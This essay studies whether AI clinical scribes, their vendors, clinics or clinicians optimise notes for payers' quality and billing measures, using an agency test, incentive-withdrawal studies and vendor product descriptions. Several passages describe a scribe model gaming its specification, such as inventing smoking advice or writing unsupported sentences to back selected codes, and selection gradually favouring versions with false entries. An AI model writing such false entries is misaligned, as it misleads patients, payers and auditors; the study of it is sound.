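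Applying the test to a scribe means asking how each part of the system would respond if NCQA stopped counting smoking advice and the other parts carried on as before. The model would write the same note from the same recording and prompt, because its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, would stay the same. (A scribe with instructions to raise quality scores and access to the current rules might adapt.) A vendor that builds whatever its customers request would drop a smoking prompt only once they asked. A salaried doctor might not notice the change. The health system would probably move its reminders and coders to measures that still counted, and an insurer would probably stop paying practices for smoking advice.

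The test is about how each part behaves, which may not affect the score. For example, if a template and a coder would each fill in a missing smoking entry, removing the template leaves the score unchanged, even though the manager who removed it was responding to the measure.

### Two clinics with the same scribe

Suppose two clinics use the same scribe, with the same model and prompts. Each has 1,000 patients who smoke, and its doctors advise 600 of them to quit. An insurer pays only one of the clinics a bonus for its smoking score. Two years later the insurer drops the measure and ends the bonus, but researchers keep calculating both clinics' scores.

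| View | Paid clinic | Unpaid clinic | After the bonus ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records are catching up with care | Score rises, with little false credit | Rises as much, with little false credit | Neither score changes |
| The model is gaming its specification | Score rises, with false credit | Rises as much, with as much false credit | Neither score changes until the vendor changes the model |
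| The institution is gaming its measure | Score rises more, with extra false credit | Rises less, with little false credit | The paid clinic's score falls towards the other's |

Researchers can distinguish the institutional view from the other two using the scores alone. They would need recordings to tell the other two apart, because those views predict the same scores and differ only in how many of the entries are false.

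Recordings would also allow a much smaller study. Suppose the scribe captures 95% of real advice at both clinics, but false entries appear for 2% of unadvised smokers at the unpaid clinic and 10% at the paid one. The scores would be 57.8% and 61.0%, and with 1,000 smokers at each clinic, that 3.2-point gap could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about 3,700 smokers per clinic for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If they could check the recordings, they would need only about 350 per clinic, of whom about 140 would be unadvised.

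In a real comparison, a gap between the clinics would not prove gaming, because the bonus might have worked as intended. Doctors at the paid clinic might advise more smokers, or its coders might miss fewer real entries. Either change would raise the clinic's score and might fade once the money stopped. In both cases, the clinic would be optimising without gaming the measure.

Giving the clinics identical prompts also rules out one way an institution could game the measure. Otherwise, the paid clinic might have asked the vendor for a prompt that calls for a line on smoking advice in every smoker's note. A second version of the experiment could let each clinic choose its own prompts. If the gap between the clinics then widened, the increase would measure how much of the institution's influence passes through the model.

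### Selection without intention

A model with frozen weights cannot adapt to a new measure, so responsibility seems to lie elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case involving a thermostat. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before, so by their definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. They treat reinforcement learning in the same way, because a trained model usually can't adapt once training ends, but the training process would have produced a different model in a different environment.

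A scribe is usually like the thermostat during a visit, but its vendor can change it between releases. Suppose the first version gives 2% of unadvised smokers a false entry. For each release, the vendor tries two new versions, whose false-entry rates happen to be one percentage point above and one point below the current version's, and keeps the one that gives its customers the better score. The version with more false entries wins each time, though it adds only 0.4 points to the score. After eight releases, the false-entry rate has reached 10% and the score has risen from 57.8% to 61.0%, although nobody at the vendor wanted any false entries.

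This kind of optimisation pressure is selection. A system that pursues a goal chooses an action because it expects a certain result, but selection requires no such expectation. If a stream washes stones into a pipe until one gets stuck, that stone will be the right size to block the pipe, even if nobody planned it. A wider pipe would have caught a bigger stone.

How quickly a vendor could select for higher quality scores depends on how it chooses between versions. Using real scores would be slow, because the vendor would need results for about 240,000 smokers per version to tell reliably which of two versions scored 0.4 points higher. It could choose much faster with an automatic grader that looked for the same lines in draft notes.

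Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, describe how Abridge updates its models. Its researchers have experimented with training on doctors' edits, but the models do not update automatically from them. Before a release, licensed clinicians compare notes from the new and current versions without knowing which is which, and then a small group of early users tries the new version. Abridge gave the economists administrative support, and their account of its internal process presumably comes from the company. If that account is right, Abridge selects models by clinicians' opinions of the notes, not by payers' scores. This could still favour notes that earn false credit if clinicians preferred notes with a line on counselling and did not check that line against the transcript.

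A model that copies payer-driven habits from old notes is harder to classify. It would keep writing the line after the measure was retired, so it fails the test, yet it raises the score. If the vendor later retrained the model on newer notes, the line should become less common some time after doctors stopped writing it. A study that followed clinics for only a year after the measure was retired could therefore miss its influence entirely.

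Kenton and colleagues describe a similar delayed influence in software that recommends content. Some researchers proposed making such software safer by having it maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, which seems to remove any incentive to change users' opinions. But if developers fitted the user model to past clicks, its predictions reflect how earlier recommendations changed people, and the software adapts to that. An investigator who looked only at the finished product would miss this influence.

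### When only the combination responds

In actor-critic, a common form of reinforcement learning, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. If the environment changes but the critic's predictions stay the same, the actor does not change its behaviour. The critic would revise its predictions in response to the change, but it takes no actions in the environment. Kenton and colleagues warn that an analyst who counted only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence its environment, when the two components together clearly are.

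A health system and its scribe can divide the work in a similar way. The managers track the measure, and the scribe writes the notes without tracking it. When the measure changes, the notes stay the same if the managers leave the prompt alone or if the vendor refuses their request to change it. The notes respond to the measure only if the managers can alter the prompt and the model follows it.

Whether a part counts as an agent depends on how the investigator divides up the system, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their method in general. If the investigator left out the bonus, for example, the clinic would seem to value its score for its own sake. For a scribe, it makes sense to separate whatever people can change separately, such as the weights, the prompt, the on-screen reminders, the coders' instructions and the bonus. Someone who says "the AI is gaming the measure" may mean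 the weights alone or the weights with the prompt, and the two claims need different evidence.

### What happened when payments stopped

The closest real equivalent to the two clinics is a comparison of Scotland and England that did not involve AI. Scotland abolished its payments under the Quality and Outcomes Framework in April 2016, while England kept them. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 measures that both countries went on collecting for three years. The study began with 979 Scottish practices and 7,921 English ones. The table shows five of the results.

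| Measure | Change in Scotland relative to England after three years | How the evidence enters the record |
|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | −40.2 points | Staff tick a box |
| Foot screening for diabetes | −22.8 points | Staff tick a box |
| Controlled blood pressure in patients with hypertension | −13.7 points | Staff enter a reading, which counts only in a coded field |
| Blood sugar below the loosest of three targets | −5.0 points | The laboratory result arrives automatically |
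| Drugs to prevent clots in heart disease | −1.4 points (not statistically significant) | Mostly through electronic prescriptions |

Scores fell most where practices had the most control over what went into the record. Practices evidently responded to the payments, at least partly by changing what they recorded. Morales and colleagues think that losing the payments probably made care itself slightly worse. They can't say how much of the 40-point fall in care plans was real, because a practice could tick the box without evidence that the plan was complete or good.

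When the National Health Service in England stopped paying for the 12 measures that Minchin and colleagues studied, it continued to pay for six others, including advice to stop smoking for patients with chronic illnesses. *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care* (Isles, 2018) reports no important change in recorded smoking advice over the next three years. Over the same period, recorded lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure, which practices were no longer paid for, fell by 71.6 points. The same practices recorded both kinds of advice, so a general change in their staff or software would not easily explain the difference.

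Other British studies point the same way. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 of them in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*. Three years after payments were removed from 31 measures, recorded quality was a median of 12.8 points lower than earlier trends predicted. The median fall was 46.1 points for complex processes such as foot screening but only 2.8 points for treatments. They also cite evidence that blood pressure readings were systematically lower at times of year when they counted towards payment. This is a version of the two-clinic test within a single practice, since the incentive applies at some times of year and not others.

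But scores do not always fall much when the money stops. In Tower Hamlets, in east London, 29 of 36 practices left the framework. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) found a small but statistically significant reduction in scores, although the practices that left had moved to a local scheme with its own incentives. In American VA hospitals, improvements in care for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia lasted for up to three years after incentives ended, according to a literature review in *Discontinuation of performance-based financing in primary health care*.

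Habit may explain some of these results. *An interrupted time-series analysis of the effects of withdrawal of financial incentives* examined how often Scottish doctors recorded atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, as resolved. Because this is largely a matter of recording, the researchers might have expected a large change when payments ended, but they did not find one. They suggest that the practice may have become normal, though it was also already rare in Scotland. A steady score after a measure is retired is therefore only weak evidence that nobody was responding to the payment, although a fall is good evidence that someone was.

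### Comparisons that could include scribes

Researchers could repeat these studies with AI scribes by following clinics with and without them before and after a measure loses its reward. If doctors who type their own notes stop recording advice but scribes keep drafting it, recorded advice should fall less at the clinics with scribes. If it fell just as far at both, someone who handles the notes after they are drafted, such as a coder, would probably be responsible.

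NCQA is retiring ten HEDIS measures for 2027, which is too recent for anyone to have compared the years before and after. Most of the ten are poor tests of a scribe because they concern areas such as dental care, opioid doses and monitoring tests. A fuller note could affect the two that count people with a diagnosed mental health or substance use disorder. However, a higher share of diagnosed members isn't obviously better, so plans may have had little reason to raise it. NCQA will not maintain the retired measures, so researchers would have to keep calculating them from the 2026 rules.

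The Medicare Advantage star ratings may be more convenient to study, because CMS has continued to monitor and publish measures after dropping them from the ratings (Reid, Kommareddi and colleagues, *Does Removing Financial Incentives Lead to Declines in Performance?*, 2021). Morales and colleagues list that study among those that found no decline. They suggest that scores may have held up because the incentives were part of wider efforts to improve care. The 11 measures that CMS chose to remove in April 2026 could also be studied, but CMS dropped some of them because most plans scored similarly (Healthcare Brew, *What does a star system makeover mean for Medicare Advantage?*, 2026), which leaves less variation to study.

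Researchers could also compare one doctor's patients under different insurers, since the doctor, scribe and model would stay the same while the payment differed. If the model is the source of false credit, it should appear about equally often whoever insures the patient. If the institution is the source, diagnoses that raise risk scores should increase most among Medicare Advantage patients whose insurer shares the extra revenue with the clinic. Insurers' patients differ in age and health, so researchers should compare how much each group's records changed after the scribe was introduced. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (Chang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) ranks Medicare Advantage contracts by coding intensity, which could help researchers choose which insurers to compare.

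No known published scribe study reports results by payer. Holmgren and colleagues knew who insured each patient at UCSF but used this only to adjust their estimates. Aslim and colleagues found a much larger effect at another academic health network, where access to Abridge raised doctors' monthly work relative value units by about 20%. Doctors saw more patients and had more visits at the two highest billing levels. Aslim and colleagues conclude that the higher levels reflect care that doctors actually delivered, but they did not check notes against recordings. If they are right, visits should have become more complex even among patients whose insurers pay a fixed monthly amount, for whom a higher billing level earns nothing extra.

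This comparison could also miss gaming. A clinic might set up the same smoking reminder for all its patients because a third of them belong to a plan that pays a bonus. Its records would then look the same for every insurer.

Researchers could also compare the same product in the United States and the NHS, where general practices do not bill by the complexity of each visit. This would be a reasonable test for billing levels but a poor one for quality measures, which the NHS also uses. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 45 people during an NHS pilot in the English Midlands. Primary care staff there wanted the notes to contain the terms that the Quality and Outcomes Framework requires for coding. The pilot also shows how hard it is to keep the product constant. The supplier said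 that clinicians kept wanting to adjust their prompts, while the organisation insisted on approving any changes. The study did not measure quality scores or include an American site.

Scotland and England might provide a better comparison for quality measures. A vendor could supply the same scribe, with the same model and prompts, to practices in both countries, but only the English practices would earn framework payments. If recordings showed that English notes contained more false entries than Scottish notes for the paid measures, but no more for unpaid ones, the practices would probably be the cause.

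### Cause and responsibility

One objection is that this is the wrong question, because whether someone is optimising doesn't settle whether they are at fault. Suppose a doctor skims a draft and signs a false line about smoking advice. She would have signed it without the measure too, so by this test she is not optimising, but she is still responsible for the line because she signed it. Similarly, a vendor might know that its scribe invents advice and leave the fault alone because repairs are expensive. It would do the same without the measure, but that is no excuse. A clinic that responds to a bonus by advising more smokers does count as optimising under this test, yet it has done nothing wrong.

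The objection is correct about blame, which also depends on what people knew, what they had promised and what they could have prevented. The test can supply some of that evidence. A manager who added a smoking template in the month an insurer announced its bonus, and removed it when the bonus ended, would struggle to call the extra entries an accident. But the test's main use is to predict what will happen when someone changes one part of the system, which doesn't depend on who is to blame. It may be fair to discipline the doctor who signed the false line, but if the line came from a prompt that her clinic chose to earn its bonus, the scribe will put it in the next doctor's draft as well.

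## What vendors design their products to do

Vendors can build a payer's requirements into a scribe without training the model on them, as clinics can through a prompt. Vendors decide which headings a note has, what data the software loads before a visit, what the doctor sees during it and which warnings appear before she signs. Their websites and press releases are good evidence of what they have built and what they expect customers to pay for, but poor evidence of the products' effects, because vendors choose which results to publish and rarely include a comparison group.

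### Templates and payers' lists

The simplest method is to give each element of a measure its own heading in the note. One measure for children aged 3 to 17, in NCQA's *HEDIS MY 2025 Measure Description*, is based on evidence of a body mass index percentile, nutrition counselling and physical activity counselling. A vendor could put three matching headings in its check-up template. If the doctor hasn't mentioned exercise, the blank section could remind her to do so before the family leaves. But a model might invent advice to fill the section, as the models in the Abridge experiments invented vital signs, and this would hide the omission. Compliance guidance in UTHealth Houston's *Ambient Documentation* warns that AI may write notes that "exceed what was discussed or performed".

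Vendors do tailor sections in this way. Abridge's *Innovation at the Speed of Trust* (2026) describes how clinicians and engineers refine the "recipes" that shape each section of a note. Its example is surgery, where a note must record the discussion of risks and benefits and justify the operation as medically necessary. Abridge does not publish the recipes, so outsiders can't tell whether any has a slot for a quality measure, or what the model should do when it has nothing to put there.

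Navina, whose scribe also draws on patients' past records, starts from the payer's list of care gaps. According to Navina's *Boost quality performance with AI-powered care gap management*, the software loads the list and searches the records for evidence that would close each gap. A quality team reviews the results, and the clinician gets alerts about the gaps that remain. Managers can track the rate for each measure on a dashboard.

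Some of this raises scores before anyone sees the patient. Navina says one in three gaps closes because of evidence its software found. If that evidence is a report of a colonoscopy at another hospital, closing the gap is a clear case of better capture. The software also looks for reasons to exclude patients from a measure, which can raise a score, as exception reporting did in England.

Navina says in a brochure that its workspace for quality teams prioritises "compliant, triple-weighted, and excludable measures". Triple-weighted measures count three times in a plan's star rating. Many of them are health outcomes, such as blood sugar control, so starting with them could do patients a lot of good. But a team that also prioritised finding patients to exclude from a measure would be working to raise the score rather than to improve their health.

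Navina also sells to health plans. Before a visit, a plan's coders and quality staff can send the doctor diagnosis codes and notes about care gaps, so an insurer's employee can suggest a diagnosis for which Medicare will pay the insurer more. Navina says that clinicians accept 77% of its AI's suggestions and that risk scores rise by an average of 0.278. A score of 1.0 represents an average Medicare patient, so if 0.278 is the rise per patient, it adds more than a quarter of an average patient's payment. Navina gives no baseline for the figure and does not say how many of the accepted suggestions were correct.

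### Criteria on the screen

Abridge developed its Care Signals product with Kaiser Permanente, according to Abridge's *Context-Aware Clinical Intelligence Available to Every Clinician at Partner Health Systems*. Kaiser both insures and treats its members, so it gains directly when their recorded diagnoses raise its Medicare payments. Before a visit, Abridge combines payer files, registries and the patient's records into a list of conditions for the doctor to review. During the conversation, the screen shows whether each condition has met the MEAT criteria.

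Coders use these criteria to judge whether a note supports a diagnosis. The letters stand for monitored, evaluated, assessed and treated. According to Apixio's *Lighten Your Administrative Load While Closing More Diagnosis and Documentation Gaps*, a doctor monitors a condition by following its symptoms and progression, and evaluates it by looking at test results or the response to medication. Assessing it means judging its current state, such as whether it is stable. Treatment includes prescribing a drug or referring the patient to a specialist.

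Suppose the patient with the bad knee also has diabetes, which nobody has recorded this year. Medicare does not carry diagnoses over from one year to the next when it calculates risk scores, so her insurer's file lists the diabetes as a gap. The doctor sees the gap on the screen and, in an exchange that could take fifteen seconds, asks about her blood sugar readings and says, "Let's keep you on the same dose of metformin." The question counts as monitoring the diabetes, and the decision about metformin counts as treating it.

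This makes recordings less useful as evidence. The doctors whom researchers taped in Nottinghamshire had no reason to say anything for the sake of the record, but a doctor using Care Signals can satisfy a criterion by saying the right words aloud. A recording would show that she said them, but not whether she had thought about the dose.

Abridge (2026) has announced that its software will suggest topics for doctors to discuss during the visit, and that its decision-support tool will incorporate health systems' own quality benchmarks. If those benchmarks included smoking advice, a doctor might see a prompt about smoking while the patient was still in the room. Abridge is also working with Availity, a network that connects insurers and providers, to highlight gaps in documentation during the conversation (Abridge, 2026). The partnership began with prior authorisation, the approval that insurers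 require before some treatments.

### Codes first and checks last

Ambience Healthcare calls its scribe "coding-aware" and criticises competitors' scribes as "coding naive". In *Ambulatory CDI*, the company says its software suggests codes for the clinician to review and "structures documentation to support selected codes". CDI stands for clinical documentation improvement, the work of making notes specific enough to code. According to *Ambience’s compliance-first approach to documentation*, the scribe also reads existing diagnoses from the patient's record, so a line about kidney disease may draw on the record as well as the conversation.

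A good argument for this order is that a scribe with the code can use the term a coder needs. For example, a doctor who tells a patient "the sugar has been affecting your feet" is probably describing diabetic nerve damage. The risk is still that the scribe writes a sentence to support a wrong code.

Another feature closely matches Neprash's example of a preventive visit that turns into a visit about a medical problem. During wellness visits, Ambience Healthcare's software recommends adding a visit code with modifier 25, which indicates to the insurer that the doctor also dealt with a separate problem. The software also supplies "justifying documentation", and the company says the feature boosts reimbursement. The company advertises an average of $4.50 in extra revenue per visit. If a subscription costs $300 to $500 a month, the range Neprash gives for scribes in general, the extra revenue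 from between 67 and 111 visits a month would cover it.

Ambience also sells a tool that checks diagnoses the clinician has already selected. The HCC Compliance Validator launched in September 2025, with eight organisations already using it (Ambience Healthcare, 2025). It compares each diagnosis with the MEAT criteria and flags missing support before the clinician signs. Assessment and treatment are mandatory, so a note that only mentioned a symptom would not pass. Ambience presents the tool as protection against audits. The company says improper Medicare Advantage payments exceeded $19 billion in the 2024 financial year, of which $1.09 billion was due to insufficient documentation.

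A doctor who sees a flag can delete the diagnosis, attend to the condition or just add a sentence. Deleting an unsupported diagnosis makes the record more accurate and lowers the risk score, so the validator could reduce overcoding. Ambience says it coaches clinicians to substantiate the codes they select, but does not report how often they drop one. If they almost never do, the tool mainly makes existing codes easier to defend.

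Abridge has added a later check for hospital stays. The check compares claims with the bedside conversation before the hospital sends the bill, according to Pennic (2026) in *Abridge Enters the Mid-Revenue Cycle with Pre-Bill AI*. It could catch a diagnosis that nobody discussed, but not one that a doctor mentioned only to satisfy the criteria.

### Diagnoses and services

Vendors' marketing tends to blur the difference between recording a diagnosis and providing a service. Abridge's *Ambient AI for Revenue Cycle* promises that one conversation "drives accurate risk adjustment, closes care gaps, and protects revenue". On the Care Signals page, a care gap is usually a condition that needs review and documentation, whereas Navina's quality alerts concern services that a measure counts. Most of the features described here target diagnoses.

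| Feature | What it is mainly aimed at | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Abridge's Care Signals | Diagnoses for risk adjustment | Before and during the visit |
| Navina's suggested conditions | Diagnoses for risk adjustment | Before and during the visit |
| Navina's HEDIS and Stars alerts | Services and results that quality measures count | Before and during the visit |
| Ambience's code suggestions | Diagnoses and billing levels | As the software drafts the note |
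| Ambience's HCC Compliance Validator | Diagnoses for risk adjustment | Before the signature |

Care Signals and the validator could therefore improve a clinic's risk-adjusted outcomes, but they would not directly raise the share of smokers who received help to quit. Ambience says its notes already satisfy "quality requirements", but it doesn't name any measure. Its tool for hospital doctors comes closer to affecting quality scores. The company says the tool helps them track complications and record which conditions were present on admission. A pressure sore that a patient had on arrival generally doesn't count against the hospital, but one that developed on the ward may.

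Navina's alerts are the clearest example of a vendor building quality measures into its product. Navina presents the alerts as a way to boost HEDIS and star-rating performance, separately from its features for risk scores. But a sentence in a drafted note cannot easily raise every measure the alerts cover. For example, Navina lists blood sugar control among the measures that improved for its customers, and that measure requires a numeric result. The improvement probably came from finding missing results, testing more patients or controlling their diabetes better, and only finding missing results could happen without a change in care.

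### When a prompt leads to care

The best defence of these designs is that a reminder can lead doctors to provide the missing care. A payer measures smoking advice because it wants doctors to give more of it. If an alert leads a doctor to advise a smoker to quit, and the scribe records this, the score rises because care has improved. Trina Davis, a family physician at Kaiser, says in the company's announcement that Care Signals is "not forcing me to do anything" and helps her look after the whole person. NCQA held a session on the general idea at an event in October 2026, and its *Improving Quality and Stars in the Digital Age* (2026) describes a move from reporting on quality afterwards to closing gaps during ordinary work.

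The same alert could also raise the score by adding the missing sentence to the note without any change in care. Suppose the hypothetical clinic has the more accurate version of its scribe, with false entries for only 2% of unadvised smokers, and scores 57.8%. After it switches on a smoking alert, its score rises to 67.1%. Its doctors may now be advising 700 smokers instead of 600, or they may still be advising 600 and accepting the suggested line without having the conversation, so that false entries have risen to about 25% of unadvised smokers.

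Prescription counts could help separate these explanations. If a fifth of smokers who get advice also get a prescription to help them quit, prescriptions should rise from 120 to 140 in the first case and stay at 120 in the second. Researchers would need several clinics to detect this difference reliably. The rise might be smaller than 20, because patients who get advice only after an alert may be less interested in quitting. More recorded advice without more prescriptions, as in England after the payments began, would be evidence against the alerts.

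Doctors might also respond with token advice. A doctor who says "You should really stop smoking" while leaving the room has given real advice, and it can count towards the federal measure. That advice would show up in a recording of the visit but not in a count of prescriptions. Researchers could ask patients whether they remembered the advice and found it useful, and track how many quit.

For a suggested diagnosis, the equivalent evidence is in test results and orders. Doctors usually diagnose chronic kidney disease from signs of kidney damage or reduced function that last at least three months, so researchers could check whether patients with a newly recorded diagnosis had test results showing this. They could also check whether doctors changed a drug, ordered a follow-up test or made a referral. As with the maternity anaemia figures, a large rise in diagnoses without more treatment would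 suggest that the prompts had mostly changed the record, though the diagnoses could still be correct.

A randomised trial would give the best answer. Abridge already releases new note models to randomised groups of clinicians, so it could presumably do the same with Care Signals and compare orders, prescriptions and patients' reports between the groups. No vendor is known to have published such a trial of its prompts.

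### How vendors choose what to release

Vendors also shape notes more slowly, by choosing which versions of their models to keep. At Abridge, AI models first compare a new version's notes with the current version's and check for invented or misattributed information. Company clinicians then review real examples, and outside auditors review hundreds more. Once the new version is in use, a dashboard tracks how many stars doctors give the notes and how much they edit them. Abridge moves a version to general release when it consistently does better on these measures.

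A doctor won't edit a false line she doesn't notice, and it is unlikely to lower her rating, so the final stage would do little to stop it. The earlier checks for invented content matter much more. Doctors' feedback can also push a product towards fuller notes. Oberst, Liang and Lipton, three Abridge researchers, recall in *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation* that early users complained about medical problems missing from the plan. After the company fixed this, the complaints shifted to how the notes presented the problems.

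Even a change of style can affect coding. Abridge says that in some specialties it cut the rate of redundant phrases such as "history of" in one section from 46.8% to 2.5%. Coders often take "history of cancer" to mean that the patient no longer has it, so removing the phrase in the wrong place could cause a past illness to be coded as current. Abridge's product manager acknowledges that using "history of" or "severe" can affect billing. The company reports the change as a quality improvement and gives no figures for its effect on codes.

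Some of Abridge's research shows what a rubric for notes might reward. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) used doctors' comments on Abridge's notes to build a checklist of 25 questions about the assessment and plan. An AI model answered the questions for each note, and the score was the share answered "yes". Every question had to apply to every visit, so "not applicable" was not allowed. One question was whether the note clearly documented recommendations and patient education, so an accurate note of a visit with no education could lose a point.

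Other questions on the list have the opposite effect. One is whether the plan reflects what the doctor and patient discussed, and another is whether the note confuses the patient's statements with the doctor's recommendations. The second should catch a scribe that turned the daughter's pleas into medical advice. Zhou and colleagues used the checklist only in offline research and say it is not meant for optimising reimbursement or coding. They also note that a checklist built from feedback can miss problems that users don't mention, which would include flattering errors that nobody notices.

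Outside benchmarks can favour fuller notes too. Vals AI scores models' clinical notes against 100 rubrics and finds that scores tend to rise with length. Longer notes may score higher because they omit less, but a vendor that chose its model by these scores would probably get notes with more lines for a coder to find. Nabla, another scribe company, includes expert-reviewed diagnosis codes in its automatic tests, according to its *Raising the bar for AI-powered clinical documentation*. If those tests penalise extra codes as well as missing ones, they should discourage overcoding.

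Abridge discloses more about its criteria than about its results. It evaluates its products for safety, accuracy, fairness and usability, and has AI models grade thousands of notes a day. It does not list any payer's quality score among its criteria. *Early Access Impact Results from OpenAI’s GPT-5.5* (Asawa, Sanders and Gupta, 2026) reports a 25% relative gain on a rubric-based test of clinical quality, but for the tool that answers doctors' medical questions, not the one that drafts notes. It also says that Abridge would reject a model that improved in one respect but became materially worse in others. Abridge has not published the full rubrics for its notes, the weight of each criterion, or how often a new version adds counselling that nobody gave.

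### What customers reward

Customers can select for financial results even if a vendor's engineers never look at them. Abridge (2026) published an interview about how Northwestern Medicine, a Chicago health system, chose between three scribes in a four-month evaluation. Northwestern's financial criteria included work relative value units, "RAF score optimization" (raising patients' risk scores) and the share of claims that insurers denied. Under clinical outcomes, it listed documentation time, after-hours work and clinicians' satisfaction. It listed no HEDIS measures or other quality scores.

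| | Change in monthly relative value units | Change in visits | Implied change per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abridge | +6.3% | +15.1% | −8% |
| Vendor A | +4.2% | +5.9% | −2% |
| Vendor B | +5.3% | +2.9% | +2% |

The last column assumes that both changes cover the same doctors and months. If they do, Northwestern chose the product with the largest increase in visits, even though billing per visit fell, so it does not seem to have selected only for more intensive coding. But Northwestern also credited Abridge with better results on risk scores, and the interview includes no figures for those.

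Vendors know what buyers look for, and Abridge advertises both 95% retention among users in 22 paediatric specialties and an increase at Riverside in diagnoses that raise risk scores. Retention depends mostly on whether doctors like the notes, while the increase in diagnoses appeals to the executives who sign the contract. A company that kept developing features that improved both figures could gradually move towards fuller coding without anyone intending to exaggerate.

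### Whose optimisation it is

On the view that records are catching up with care, the payer and the doctor are optimising care itself, and the software helps them remember and record it. Navina's search for old test results fits this view well. Its alerts fit too, if they lead to treatment or advice that patients would otherwise have missed.

The case for blaming the model is strongest when the product's design gives the model a criterion to satisfy. If Ambience's scribe wrote an unsupported sentence because it was instructed to support a selected code, the model and its prompt together would be gaming a specification, even though no one had trained the weights on a payer's measure. Ambience's training on expert-labelled codes is a separate source of pressure on the model. A screen that only shows the doctor an open gap gives the model no such criterion, so the model is not to blame for a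 false line that she then adds.

The institutional view explains most of why these features exist. Payers supply the lists, health systems buy the software, and vendors advertise higher risk scores and quality rates to both. These products can also respond quickly to a change in the measures. If NCQA retired a measure, the payer could drop it from its list of care gaps, and the alert would disappear when the software next loaded the list. But a heading in a template would stay until somebody edited it.

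## What clinicians keep, change and sign

A drafted line enters the record only when a clinician signs it, whatever the vendor builds into its scribe. Clinicians could therefore optimise notes for a score themselves, by keeping lines that help it and deleting lines that don't. They can influence the record when they choose a template or style, speak findings aloud for the scribe, edit the draft, or sign it unchanged.

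### Choosing a style and choosing sections

A standing instruction to the scribe can matter more than any single edit, because it applies to every later note. Abridge's *Ambient AI prompt editing* presents such instructions as a way to spend less time on "mechanical edits". But a request for shorter notes may cause the scribe to leave out counselling the doctor gave, and a request for a line on smoking in every plan may cause it to record counselling that never took place. *Listening to the note*, an interview study, suggests that tailored prompts may reduce the need for rewriting. Less rewriting saves time but gives the doctor fewer chances to notice a false line.

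Clinicians also choose which parts of a draft to use. At UC Irvine Health in California, they can insert up to four sections: the history of the present illness, the physical exam, the results, and the assessment and plan (*Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, 2026). Guo, Hu and colleagues sampled 200 edited notes from the same health system for *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026). Of these, 149 included the scribe's history and 135 its plan, but only 18 included its physical exam. If that is typical, few of the exams that scribes invent reach the record there. Advice to stop smoking would normally go in the history or the plan, which clinicians use much more often.

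No known study compares the quality scores of clinicians who chose different settings.

### Speaking for the scribe

The Irvine team also interviewed 30 regular users of Abridge, half of them in primary care, for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Many had changed the way they talk when using the software. One doctor now names the arm aloud when a patient points to a rash on it. Another says standard phrases such as "lungs are clear" during the examination, and others summarise the visit at the end.

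The Hospitalist points out that scribes can only document what someone says aloud, so this habit should mostly make notes more complete. But, as with the criteria in Abridge's Care Signals, a recording would show only that the doctor said the words, not that she had listened to the lungs. Counselling consists of what the doctor says, so the risk there lies more in the closing summary. If she ends with "and we talked about smoking", the scribe may record that she gave advice even if she only asked how much the patient smokes. An auditor would need the whole recording to discover that she gave none.

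Guo and colleagues say nobody knows how thoroughly clinicians narrate what they want in the note. They propose testing whether templates could cue clinicians to use wording during the visit that can go straight into the note. If a clinic based those cues on a payer's measure, its doctors would be tailoring what they say to that measure before the scribe drafted anything.

### What the edits contain

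Guo and colleagues compared the draft and final versions of 314 sections from the 200 notes, which came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. Software marked each changed word, and eight coders grouped the changes into 713 edits. Tests, procedures and orders were a subject of 40.0% of the edits, symptoms of 30.3%, medication of 27.3% and diagnoses of 25.9%. An edit could concern more than one subject.

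Smoking comes under social context, which featured in 17.8% and also covers alcohol, work and living arrangements. The published totals do not separate additions from deletions. Clinicians often shortened, moved or removed social details, which would lower a smoking score if they cut the smoking advice too. The researchers had no recordings, so they could not tell whether an edit corrected an error or introduced one.

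Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of Irvine notes in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, with 62,811 pairs of draft and final sections from two vendors' scribes. They used a list of 536 terms to search for hedging, meaning words such as "likely" or "possible" that express uncertainty. In the passages they reworded, clinicians added hedging in 4,803 sections and removed it from 3,135.

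This matters for coding because American rules for outpatient visits don't allow coders to code a diagnosis that the doctor calls only probable or suspected. Clinicians who edited mainly to raise risk scores would therefore tend to remove doubt, not add it. The reworded passages contained 49% more hedging terms after editing, but they were also about 43% longer, so the amount of hedging per word hardly changed. The study's list of hedging terms also includes "or" and "if", which often have nothing to do with a diagnosis. The study is decent evidence that clinicians did not push the notes strongly towards certainty, but only weak evidence that they pushed them towards doubt.

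Zhou and colleagues started with 98,311 pairs and excluded those with no final text or no recorded specialty. The results would therefore also miss the most drastic kind of selection, in which a doctor throws away an entire section.

Clinicians mention coding more when they explain their own edits. Of the 30 whom Guo and colleagues interviewed, 25 mentioned coding, legal or evidentiary reasons. One specialist documents how ill patients are so that "our expected mortality is appropriate" when reviewers compare actual with expected deaths. This is the nearest published example of a clinician editing drafts with a performance measure in mind. Such edits affect the measure through risk adjustment, but this example is not evidence of false credit, since the patients may be exactly as ill as the note records.

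Other interviewees add things the scribe missed, such as advance care planning, functional assessments at Medicare wellness visits, and screening questions to which the patient answered no. Some of these could count towards a quality measure, and the clinicians said they had happened. Clinicians also make edits that lower coding intensity, for instance when the scribe has turned a keyword mentioned in passing into a separate diagnosis or added a past illness to the current plan. But the interviewees were volunteers, two of them had co-written the study, and few people would tell a colleague that they had left a false statement in a note to earn a bonus.

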